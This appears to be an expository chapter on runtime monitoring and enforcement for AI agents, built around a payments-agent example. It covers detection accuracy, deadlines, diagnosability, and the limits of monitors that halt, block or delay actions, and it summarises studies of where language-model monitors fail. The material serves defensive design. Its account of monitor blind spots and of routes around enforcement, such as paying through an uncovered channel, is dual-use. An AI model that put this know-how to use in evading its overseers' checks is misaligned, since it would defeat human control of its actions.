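Chandra and Toueg consider networks in which a message can take any length of time to arrive, so a crashed process looks the same as a slow one. A detector that suspects processes after a fixed wait will sometimes be wrong, but one that waits forever will miss every crash. The usual compromise is to lengthen the wait after each mistake. In many real networks, the wait eventually becomes long enough that false suspicions of at least one process stop. This gives eventual weak accuracy, but does not guarantee a time by which it will hold.

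The word "eventually" makes it hard to judge whether a monitor complies. Strong accuracy is a safety property, so a single false suspicion in a log disproves it. Eventual accuracy and completeness are liveness properties, so no finite log could show that a monitor had failed an Eventually Perfect specification, even if it had wrongly flagged 5,000 healthy payments a day for ten years. Chandra and Toueg acknowledge that no real system can maintain such a condition forever. They use "for ever" because their model has no clock with which to define "long enough", but in practice the condition only has to hold until the task is done. A company that has clocks should replace "eventually" with a number.

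Eventual accuracy is still useful in design, because some tasks can tolerate endless mistakes. Chandra and Toueg's main example is *consensus*, in which every process proposes a value and all correct processes must settle on the same one. A detector with strong completeness and eventual weak accuracy is enough for consensus if more than half of the processes never crash. Such a detector may keep adding correct processes to its lists of suspects and removing them forever, and it may suspect some of them the whole time.

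The method works in rounds, and the processes take turns as coordinator. Each process sends the coordinator its preferred value and the round in which it adopted that value. The coordinator waits for answers from a majority, picks the most recently adopted value and sends it to everyone. A process that receives the value adopts it and accepts, while a process that suspects the coordinator refuses. If a majority accepts, the coordinator announces the decision. Otherwise the next process takes over.

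A false suspicion can waste a round, but it cannot produce two different decisions. Any two majorities share at least one member, so once a majority has adopted a value, every later coordinator learns of it and proposes the same value. Once the detector is accurate enough, a coordinator that nobody suspects gets its turn and the processes decide. If the detector never becomes accurate enough, they may never decide, but they still cannot reach different decisions. Chandra and Toueg show that the majority is essential, because if half of the processes may crash, the processes in each half of a network can wrongly conclude that the other half has crashed and settle on different values before the delayed messages arrive.

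The accuracy a monitor needs therefore depends on what the system does with its alarms. If a false alarm only triggers a second check that delays a payment by ten minutes, the company can tolerate occasional false alarms indefinitely. If it leads the agent to delete the supplier's record, even one may be unacceptable. Weak accuracy is very useful for consensus but would be nearly worthless here, because it would protect only one supplier from false alarms.

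Chandra and Toueg also mention Isis, a system that crashed any process it wrongly suspected. The applications running on Isis therefore never saw its detector make a mistake. A payments monitor could do something similar by blocking every account it flags and then counting blocked accounts as faulty. To prevent this, an accuracy requirement has to define a correct alarm by the state of the record before the monitor acted.

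### Deadlock monitors with proofs

*Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* is a good modern example of a detection specification, because it states the requirement precisely and proves that a particular monitor meets it. It considers a network of services that send one another queries and wait for the replies. A set of services is deadlocked if each is waiting for another member of the set. No member can answer until it receives the reply it is waiting for, so a deadlock never ends by itself, and the chance that it might end is no reason for a monitor not to report it.

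To make the first two of the three requirements mentioned earlier precise, the specification compares the monitored network with the same network without its monitors:

- *Soundness:* if the monitored network reports a deadlock, the network without monitors has one.
- *Completeness:* if the network without monitors has a deadlock, the monitored network can continue in a way that leads to a report.

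A deadlock is defined in terms of the network without monitors, so no monitor can influence what counts as one. The two conditions are still not enough, because monitors that froze all traffic before any deadlock formed would satisfy both: there would be nothing to report. The third requirement, that monitors not disturb the services, rules this out.

The completeness condition also requires only that a report *can* follow, so a network that kept doing other things and never reported would comply. The researchers close this gap with a further theorem: if every component able to act eventually gets its turn, an assumption known as *fairness*, then every deadlock is eventually reported. They checked their main results with the proof assistant Coq, except for the last step of this theorem, which they argued by hand.

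Each service has its own monitor, which sees only that service's incoming and outgoing messages. When the service sends a query, its monitor creates a unique token called a probe and treats the service as blocked until the reply arrives. If another service then queries the blocked one, the blocked service's monitor sends its probe to the service that asked. When the monitor of another blocked service receives the probe, it forwards the probe to any services waiting for that service. A probe that returns to the monitor that created it has travelled round a circle of waiting services, so that monitor raises an alarm.

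The proof depends on two facts that stay true throughout every run. The monitors never underestimate the set of blocked services, so they miss no deadlock, and they never overestimate it in a way that could cause a false alarm. The researchers first tried sending probes in the opposite direction, from each waiting service to the one it was waiting for, but this could violate the second fact. Suppose A waits for B, and B waits for C. B's monitor sends a probe to C, but C has just replied to B and then queried A. The probe travels from C to A and back to B, where it arrives before C's reply. B's monitor reports a deadlock although the reply that will free B is already on its way.

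A payments company can copy the form of this specification, including its explicit assumptions. In place of fairness, it might assume that suppliers eventually answer requests for confirmation. The proof is harder to copy because everything needed to recognise a deadlock passes through the monitors as messages, whereas the true owner of a bank account is a fact outside the company's systems.

Language-model agents pose a further difficulty because they often produce different outputs from the same inputs. Khan has machine-checked proofs that detectors for stale generation and three related faults are both sound and complete, but the proofs of completeness assume that an agent given the same inputs always produces the same output. Without that assumption, only soundness is guaranteed. The reported faults are real, but the detectors may miss others, and a monitor that never reports anything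 would meet the same guarantee.

### Agents that could repair what they did not notice

A restoration requirement would be enough if a sufficiently capable agent noticed its own faults. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested something close to this. They had AI agents write programs that carry out a task without calling a model at every step. The agents improved the programs over repeated trials, and a new version was kept only if it did the task better. For some program formats, the researchers also instructed the agents to write checks on whatever the program's rules relied on.

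The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment in ways that left the task possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance, and a check as silent if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes. Finally, they called the agent back for every failure to see whether it could repair the program without being told what had changed.

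The five settings were the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that had to adjust its capacity, and AppWorld, where the program compiled a daily report from several applications. The main agent was OpenAI's Codex. Its programs' own checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% in the online service and 89% in AppWorld. They caught every failure only in Craftax, where there were just eight. But when called back, Codex repaired most of the missed failures: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld.

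A sensible check can miss a total failure. In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine to rescue divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose whenever the submarine reached a diver. After the researchers changed the game so that divers swam away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check never applied. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none, and the program raised no alarm. This is a vacuous pass of the kind described earlier. A payments monitor that checks "if the bank rejects a payment, raise an alarm" has the same weakness, because the bank may well accept a payment to the wrong account.

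Cao and colleagues then added one paragraph to the instructions. It told the agent that the program would run alone, that only a failed check could call the agent back, and that the checks should fail whenever the program could no longer achieve its task but not in normal play. In effect, this required fault detection to be both complete and accurate. Among new programs, Codex's miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a set time. Without those checks, they would still have missed 70%. False alarms in unchanged Seaquest episodes rose from 6% to 10%.

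The paragraph did not work for every model. Three open models still missed between 84% and 100% of their AppWorld failures. Asking only for broad coverage did not help either. When the researchers told Codex to write Seaquest monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no faults but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because the failures came from few programs and few kinds of change. In Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. When the researchers pooled all the programs written under the standard instructions and accounted for this clustering, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above half. The improvement process never rewarded good checks, so a process that did might produce better ones.

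The harm from the missed failures is clearer. The researchers replayed ten-day deployments in Seaquest in which a change made the program fail before the fourth day. Without repairs, the programs achieved 35% of their normal total. They achieved 46% when their own checks triggered repairs, and 81% when a separate monitor, built from records of normal runs, triggered them. Replacing the repair agent with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks added only about one percentage point.

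## Setting deadlines the monitor can meet with what it observes

The progress condition for detectors requires only that a signal come "eventually". No finite log can show a violation of this requirement, so an auditor could never catch a monitor that delayed its signal indefinitely after every fault.

### Requirements that a record can settle

Theorists call a property *monitorable* if a monitor never gets stuck without hope of an answer. After any finite record x, there must be some finite continuation w that settles the matter, because from then on either every infinite continuation β satisfies the property P or none does:

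∀x ∃w: (∀β: xwβ ∈ P) ∨ (∀β: xwβ ∉ P)

Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, credit this definition to Pnueli and Zaks. "No payment to a wrong account becomes final" is monitorable because, whatever has happened so far, a wrong payment could become final next and prove the property false. "The agent keeps reconciling its accounts forever" is not monitorable, because any finite record could be followed by endless reconciliations or by none. "An alarm eventually follows every fault" is not monitorable either, for the same reason.

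A requirement can be monitorable even if no violation of it can ever be detected. Suppose a monitor must eventually raise an alarm about a single faulty payment, a requirement written ◇alarm. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) work through a formula of this form in *Towards Partial Monitoring*. Its verdict stays undecided until the event occurs, then becomes permanently "true". The formula is monitorable because it can reach that verdict, even though the verdict can never be "false". An auditor could therefore confirm that a monitor had complied, but never that it had failed to.

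Definitions of monitorability also differ. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", which is monitorable according to Pnueli and Zaks but not according to several other authors, who count only safety properties as monitorable. A contract that asks for "monitorable requirements" is therefore ambiguous, and the drafter should ask the narrower question of whether a finite record could show that the monitor has failed. Peled and Havelund's *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* provides algorithms that determine in advance which verdicts a property allows.

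A monitor for a monitorable property can still be nearly useless. Diekert and colleagues describe one that checks whether a text uses only printable characters. Of the 128 ASCII codes, 33 are non-printable, but the monitor could react to only one of them, ignore the rest and still meet the formal definition. A payments monitor that reacted only to account numbers consisting entirely of zeros would also meet it.

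### What a deadline costs

The usual repair is to replace "eventually" with a time limit d:

□(fault ⇒ ◇≤d alarm)

If the log contains no alarm d minutes after a fault began, the monitor has violated the requirement. With this deadline, a monitor that is always late fails on its first fault, provided someone can establish afterwards when the fault began. A supplier's complaint and the payment log are usually enough to show when it began.

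The requirement is now a safety property, so a single late alarm violates it permanently. An alarm after 11 minutes counts the same as no alarm. Once the monitor has missed the deadline for a payment, the requirement no longer covers reporting that payment, although the company would still want to know so it could try to recover the money. A second, longer limit can cover this, for example ten minutes for alarms that should stop a payment and one day for reporting payments that should have been stopped but weren't.

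Someone also has to justify the time limit d. A 60-minute limit is as easy to check as a ten-minute one, but a monitor could meet the 60-minute limit while all 20 faulty payments a day became final. A one-second limit might rule out any check that involves asking the bank.

When the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. A supplier's record may be wrong for months without doing harm if no invoice arrives, so it makes sense to start the clock for stopping payments when the agent issues a payment to the wrong account. The clock should not start when the monitor first detects signs of a problem, for the same reason that restoration should not be tied to the alarm.

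### Deriving the limit from a time budget

To prevent a wrong payment from becoming final, the monitor has to detect it, someone has to decide what to do, and the payment system has to carry out the decision. All of this must finish in time:

detection + decision + action < time until the harm is final

For the payments agent, the right-hand side is 30 minutes. Suppose a reviewer needs up to 12 minutes to decide, including the alarm's time in the queue, and a cancellation takes one minute. Detection must then take less than 17 minutes. A limit of ten minutes leaves some room for delays.

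Now suppose the reviewer's queue grows, so that a decision takes 25 minutes:

| Minutes | Normal queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 12 | 25 |
| Action | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 36 |
| Time until the payment is final | 30 | 30 |
| Result | 7 minutes to spare | 6 minutes too late |

The monitor still meets its ten-minute deadline, so a report on the monitor alone would show perfect compliance while the money left the company. Detection would have to take less than four minutes to compensate. The company therefore also needs a time limit on the decision, here less than 19 minutes, and a requirement that the whole chain cancel every payment to a wrong account before the payment becomes final.

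A modest rise in false alarms can produce such a queue. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and takes six minutes to review an average alarm, and so can handle ten an hour. The monitor raises 120 alarms a day, or five an hour, and 100 of the 120 are false. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from alarm to decision as 1/(10 − 5) hours, or 12 minutes. If the false-alarm rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, false alarms increase from 100 to 162 a day, the total reaches about 7.6 alarms an hour, and the average time roughly doubles to 1/(10 − 7.6) hours, or 25 minutes.

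Each figure in the budget should also be a maximum, or at least a value that the monitor or the reviewer rarely exceeds, rather than an average. If decisions take 12 minutes on average, the budget seems to have seven minutes to spare, but under the same assumptions about 21% of decisions take longer than the 19 minutes available and come too late. The figures should hold at night too, when the agent keeps making payments and the reviewer may have gone home.

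### The fault-tolerant time interval in cars

Car engineers make the same calculation. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if the safety mechanisms do not act. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take no longer than this interval. The reaction ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state or a temporary emergency mode. In the payments example, the interval is 30 minutes, detection takes 10, and the reaction takes 13.

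The word "shortest" matters. If the agent could also send instant payments, which become final within seconds, those would need their own time budget, which would be too short for human review. The interval is defined on the condition that safety mechanisms do not act, so nobody can lengthen it by assuming that the monitor will work.

The standard also has a term for the interval between repeated diagnostic tests. Suppose the payments monitor checks all pending payments every ten minutes and each check takes two minutes. A fault can begin just after a check has examined the affected payment, so the monitor may not find it until 12 minutes later.

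In a car, the reaction is often automatic and takes a fraction of a second, but a delay like the braking suppression in the Tempe crash can still use up the available time. For a robot, the available time ends at the last point from which it can still recover, which may be well before any collision. Stopping an agent also takes time, which the deadline must allow for.

### Alarms that come before the fault

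Most tests of agent monitors record whether an alarm came but not when. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures the timing. The researchers had language models write runs of coding agents, based on 127 patterns of security incident, and marked the step at which an agent first did something harmful that its task did not authorise. Their score is the share of the bad runs that a monitor flagged in which the first alarm came at that step or up to three steps later.

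A set of 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the bad runs but scored only 0.23 for timing, compared with 0.24 for random timing. Over three-quarters of the alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only about 20% of all bad runs (0.86 × 0.23) got a timely alarm. A detector that judged the meaning of the agent's actions scored 0.89 for timing, but no method combined good timing with high recall and few false alarms. The runs are tidier than real logs, so the exact scores may not carry over to working systems.

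If a deadline set only a latest time, those premature alarms would count as very prompt detection. The requirement should therefore count an alarm as detection only if the fault was already present when the alarm began. For payments, an alarm can still count before the agent pays, because a wrong bank record is already a fault.

### Diagnosability

A deadline does not help if the evidence arrives too late or never arrives. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1995) gives a way to test for this. A *discrete-event system* changes state through separate events, such as receiving an invoice or issuing a payment. An observer sees some of the events, but not the fault itself.

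Let s be any trace that ends with a fault, and t any continuation of it. The system is *diagnosable* if there is a number n such that

|t| ≥ n ⇒ every trace that looks the same as st to the observer contains a fault

for all such s and t, where |t| is the number of events in t. In other words, at most n events after any fault, the observer has seen enough to be certain that one occurred.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, compares four small systems that differ in what the observer sees after a fault. Each has a counterpart in payments:

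| What the observer sees | Example in payments | Can the observer become certain? |
|---|---|---|
| A sign two steps after the fault | The bank's name check rejects the account soon after the agent pays | Yes, within two steps |
| No difference, ever | The payment matches the stored record, which is itself wrong | No |
| A blank at the moment of the fault | The log has a gap where a fraudster edited the record | Yes, at once |
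| A sign after any number of steps | The unpaid supplier complains one day | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

If the supplier is certain to complain but could take any length of time, the original problem with "eventually" returns. Bollig counts this system as diagnosable in a weaker sense, because the sign always comes. Sampath and colleagues' definition excludes it, because no single limit n covers every delay. The stricter definition is more useful to the payments company, but even a fixed limit doesn't help if it is longer than the time budget.

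The number n counts events, but the budget is in minutes. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) counts even events that the observer cannot see, and also covers models with clocks. The payments agent issues about seven payments a minute, so 70 payments normally take about ten minutes. But if the agent stalls after the third payment, the count stops while pending payments get closer to becoming final. The usual theory assumes that this case does not arise. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023), for example, requires that the system can always produce another event. A real monitor needs a clock so that it can also treat five minutes without an observed event as evidence.

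Engineers can check diagnosability automatically if they have a finite model. In one method, a program runs a faulty copy and a healthy copy of the model side by side and allows only steps that keep their visible events the same. If the two copies can continue like this forever after the fault, the fault may never show, and the system is not diagnosable. The original method could take time exponential in the size of the model, but *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) describes later ones that need only polynomial time. A language model has no finite description that engineers could practically use, but the process around it, including the bank's replies, the changes to records and the 30-minute wait, often does.

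### When healthy and faulty cases look alike

Evidence often only partly separates faulty cases from healthy ones. Ferrando's theorem about identical histories covers the extreme case in which the evidence does not separate them at all, and *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives a limit for partial separation.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of what the monitor sees in healthy cases, and P₁ the distribution in faulty cases. Their *total variation*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the share of healthy cases that the monitor approves and the share of faulty cases that it blocks. Every monitor then satisfies

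balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

To prove this, let A be the set of observations that the monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and by definition the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV. When healthy and faulty cases produce identical evidence, TV is 0, and no monitor can do better than chance.

A payments monitor that only compares each payment with the stored record is in this position. Suppose it also gets the result of a bank's name check, which rejects 80% of wrong accounts and 2% of right ones. TV becomes 0.78 and the best possible balanced accuracy rises to 89%. This is a large improvement, but the check would still produce about 200 false alarms a day and only 16 correct ones, because nearly all payments go to the right account.

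Xu used the inequality, a classical result in statistics, to measure how much of the available evidence language models use. In the experiment, a user asked a service for a personal detail and the assistant stated a value, which might have belonged to another customer. The monitor had to decide from the exchange whether there was a leak. In the hardest version, a coin toss determined which of two equally plausible values belonged to the user, so the evidence was the same whether or not there was a leak. Nine models all scored about 50%, the best possible result.

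In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program detected every case, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Much of the shortfall arose because the models had not been told what to look for. When Xu added a sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind, the average of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. In the hardest version, the same sentence made no real difference, as expected from the theorem.

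Xu gave the models more evidence by running the request again with another customer's data changed, then showing them both answers and a rule for comparing them. Their accuracy averaged 90.0%, compared with 50.4% when they were asked to imagine the second run. Longer transcripts did not help. Without a second run, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% over 2 to 64 turns. A later deadline therefore helps only if something that distinguishes the cases can happen in the extra time.

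The models could also answer "cannot verify", but they chose this only 12.6% of the time in cases that nobody could decide. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the healthy exchanges. All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may use visible evidence much better, but the limit applies to them too.

Drafters who judge whether two kinds of case look alike can easily miss a clue that distinguishes them. Two language models approved all 40 examples in the first version of Xu's test as undecidable. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance without understanding the question. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

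### Language models as judges of rules over time

Even when all the evidence is in the log, a monitor may fail to connect events that are far apart. The payments agent issues about 69 other payments during a ten-minute deadline. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested whether language models could judge compliance with rules that span many steps.

In one experiment, the models read artificial logs with entries such as a red oval next to a deer, and had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. The researchers varied the gap between the two events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and eventually answered almost at random, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With a rule that had 16 alternative sequences of events, the strongest models also got worse as the gap grew, and the smaller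 ones ended up guessing. Accuracy also fell when the researchers raised the number of rules from 1 to 20 or put more facts into each step.

Alamdari and colleagues propose using a language model only to label what happens at each step, while an ordinary program keeps track of the rule by rewriting it after every step. For example, if the rule is "if an invoice arrives, eventually pay it", the program adds "eventually pay this invoice" when an invoice arrives and keeps the original rule for later invoices. The program gives a verdict once the rule reduces to true or false, and it makes no mistakes about time if the labels are right.

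The researchers compared this method with language models judging alone on logs from simulated truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments. One cooking rule set a deadline. An agent that takes the knife must chop, slice or dice something within four steps, and if it doesn't, the auditor must report a violation at the fourth step, not earlier. Small models that only labelled events for the program did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so they struggled largely with reasoning about time.

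The labels remain a weak point, since the models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the science setting but only 77% to 79% in the truck setting. Better models have also replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, a program can check a ten-minute deadline exactly and with almost no computation, so there is little reason to have a language model do it.

### Bounding false alarms over a whole run

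Some faults show only gradually, so a monitor has to check repeatedly whether it has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor makes 20 independent checks on a healthy system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, no matter when the monitor stops.

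*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for machines with a learned safety certificate, which is a function B that assigns a number to every state. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average as the machine moves. If B meets these requirements, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. But a certificate learned from data may be wrong, or may become wrong when conditions change.

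The monitor in effect bets against the certificate. It starts with a score M of 1, and after each step it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (change in B)

The monitor chooses the stake λ before seeing how B changes. It raises λ when B has recently been rising and keeps it small enough that the score never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the score does not grow on average either. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

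The researchers tested this on simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each and up to 400 steps per run. With valid certificates and a 5% limit, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. With invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states in one system and 79% in another. With a simpler monitor that tracked only B, it exceeded 5% from 18% and 24% of starting states, respectively.

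The guarantee covers one run, after which the score returns to 1. If a payments company treated each day as a run, a 5% limit would allow about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the company could divide the limit by 365, but the score would then have to reach 7,300 instead of 20. If the score doubled at every step during a fault, detection would take 13 steps instead of five, and the time budget would have to allow for the extra eight. The guarantee only restricts false alarms, so it sets no limit on how long detection takes.

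In a test with a robot arm controlled by a learned model, preventing more unsafe runs meant accepting a weaker guarantee on false alarms. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set region. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs became unsafe. When alarms stopped the arm, only 19 did, and no fault-free run triggered an alarm. This result used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, which kept the 10% limit, 40 runs became unsafe.

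In one run with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the arm would have left the region at step 206. In some other runs, the arm left the region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Preventing those exits would require a sensor that reveals the fault sooner or a limit on the arm's speed that gives the monitor more time.

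## Choosing the kind of intervention

Even a punctual alarm prevents nothing unless someone or something then acts. A monitor can have five main powers over the system it watches:

| Power | What the monitor does | With the payments agent | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops the system for good | Switches the agent off | Nothing forbidden happens, but all work ends |
| Block | Refuses one action and lets the system continue | Refuses one payment | Nothing forbidden happens, and other work can go on |
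| Delay | Holds an action, then releases or drops it | Keeps a payment pending until the supplier confirms its details | An action takes effect only when the steps that belong with it are complete |
| Substitute | Replaces an action with another | Sends the money to the verified account instead | The same as blocking, and the task may also move forward |
| Insert | Takes an action that the system did not request | Pays an invoice that the agent forgot | A required action happens, if the monitor has the means to take it |

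All these guarantees hold only if the monitor can detect a forbidden action, it covers every route by which the agent could take one, and the agent cannot tamper with it. For example, a monitor on one bank's payments guarantees very little if the agent can also pay through another bank's website.

### Monitors that can only halt

A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce only safety properties. Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that observe a system's steps and have no information about its future.

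The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor must prevent the run from becoming unacceptable at any point, even if later steps would have put things right. If the monitor rejects a run, it must also do so after finitely many steps. Every violation therefore occurs within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it, which is the definition of a safety property.

A halting monitor can't enforce the requirement that an agent eventually pays every valid invoice. The agent may still pay tomorrow, so there is never a violation to halt on, and halting the agent anyway would ensure that it never pays. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except serving that customer. But the seller can comply by doing nothing, so no halting monitor can guarantee the service.

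A monitor that can only halt the system or block actions cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Its deadline makes it a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the system. A requirement to pay every invoice within 30 days has the same problem. Halting or blocking doesn't get an invoice paid, so the monitor must be able to insert the payment or have a person make it.

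Schneider notes that a halting monitor can enforce the rule about waiting if the limit counts the system's steps instead of seconds. This does little to help whoever is waiting, because a halted system takes no more steps, so the limit never runs out and the wait never ends.

### Soundness and transparency

Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that is stricter than its policy still enforces the policy. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a monitor that forbids everything. To exclude such monitors, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require two things of a monitor that enforces a policy:

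- *Soundness:* whatever the system tries to do, the run that gets through the monitor satisfies the policy.
- *Transparency:* if the run that the system proposes already satisfies the policy, it gets through unchanged, or at least with the same effect.

Soundness and transparency are useful requirements only together, because a trivial monitor can meet either one alone. Transparency only forbids certain interventions, so a monitor that never intervenes meets it, but that monitor fails soundness as soon as a wrong payment becomes final. A monitor that blocks every payment is sound, but it fails transparency on any day when all the payments are right.

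Soundness and transparency together still leave a gap, because transparency protects only runs that comply from beginning to end. A monitor cannot determine in advance whether a run will comply, so it has to let everything through until the first violation, after which transparency no longer applies. A monitor that blocks the first faulty payment and then stops the agent for good, like one of the four trivial monitors, is therefore both sound and transparent. The drafter can exclude it by stating transparency for each payment separately, so that a payment to the right account goes through whatever the agent has done with the others.

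### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors with more powers can enforce more than safety properties. Their model of such a monitor, the *edit automaton*, can suppress an action that the system requests and insert an action of its own. It can therefore delay an action by suppressing the request, letting the system continue as if the action had happened, and inserting the action later. Databases use a similar method when they make a transaction's changes visible only once the whole transaction is complete.

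Suppose a policy requires any agent that acts to eventually carry out an audit. This is not a safety property, because an agent that has not yet done its audit can still do so later. An edit automaton enforces the policy by holding back every action until the agent does the audit, then releasing all the actions in order. If the agent never does the audit, none of its actions takes effect, so the policy still holds.

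The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. The monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

The policy must also accept a run in which nothing happens, because a monitor that receives no requests has nothing to release. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every policy that an edit automaton can enforce, so even this more powerful kind of monitor cannot make an idle agent start work.

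The method can also fail when tasks overlap. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last one, it may eventually close each of them, but after the start there is never a moment when all are closed. A monitor that waits for such a moment never releases anything. The payments agent usually has many payments pending at once, so a rule that each payment must eventually get its own confirmation has the same problem. The company can avoid this by holding each payment separately and releasing it when its confirmation arrives. This changes the order of events, but the looser form of transparency allows that if the order of payments to different suppliers makes no difference.

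Transparency in this sense does not limit delay. A monitor that held every correct payment for six months before releasing it would still be transparent, so a requirement that permits delays also needs a limit on how long they last.

### Gates in front of irreversible actions

A monitor cannot always hold back an action until it sees what the agent does next. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, see what the agent does with the reply, and only then decide whether to send it, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Many of the tools that AI agents use also return a result only after the action is carried out.

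Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses what a monitor can do when every action it lets through is irreversible. Ray's *gate* examines each action just before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray assumes that the gate records which actions have taken effect and gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the proposed one. Correct answers are easier to get for some policies than for others. A program can check exactly whether the agent's transfers to a recipient stay below a daily cap, or whether the agent sends anything after the user has withdrawn its access. Deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, which may be wrong. Ray analyses such errors separately.

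The theorem covers any policy that at least one run satisfies. A gate can be both sound and transparent for the policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute, for each proposed action, whether that action would make it impossible for the run to satisfy the policy, whatever happens next.

To prove the "if" part, Ray constructs the gate. It tracks what has taken effect and blocks any action after which no continuation could satisfy the policy. The gate is sound because a run can violate a safety property only through such an action, and it is transparent because a compliant run never contains one.

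For the "only if" part, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some run x violates it, although every finite beginning of x could still continue into a compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes x one action at a time. At every step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, could still continue into a compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows all of x, which violates the policy, so the gate is not sound. Randomizing the gate's decisions does not help, because transparency would still require it to allow each action with probability one.

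Ray illustrates the limit with the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a compliant run in which the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the run violates the policy and nobody can take the payment back. Substituting another action also fails, because a different action would alter a compliant run and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

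An edit automaton could enforce this policy by buffering the payment until the confirmation arrived, then releasing both. If no confirmation came, the automaton would never release the payment. But buffering works only if the monitor can withhold the payment until the confirmation arrives. It can't do so if the confirmation is the supplier's message that the money has arrived, because the payment has to go out first.

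The payments company is better placed than Ray's gate because its payments stay reversible for 30 minutes. It can use that time as a buffer if it changes the requirement so that no payment becomes final until the supplier has confirmed its bank details. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by cancelling unconfirmed payments in minute 29. But a supplier who takes an hour to answer will not get paid at the first attempt.

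The proof of the theorem needs the definition of soundness used above, in which the whole run has to satisfy the policy. Ray's formal definition is weaker, requiring only that every finite part of the run could still be continued in a way that satisfies the policy. Under the policy about confirmations, this is always possible, since a confirmation could come later. An inactive gate would therefore be both sound and transparent for this policy under Ray's definition, and the theorem would be false.

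Ray also considers whether a tool could tell in advance if a policy forbids anything at all (a vacuity check). No program can do this for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and rules that test whether a counter is at zero. A program can do it for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The limited language can express daily caps for each recipient and bans on sending after the user withdraws access, so a drafter loses little by using it.

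### What agents do after a block

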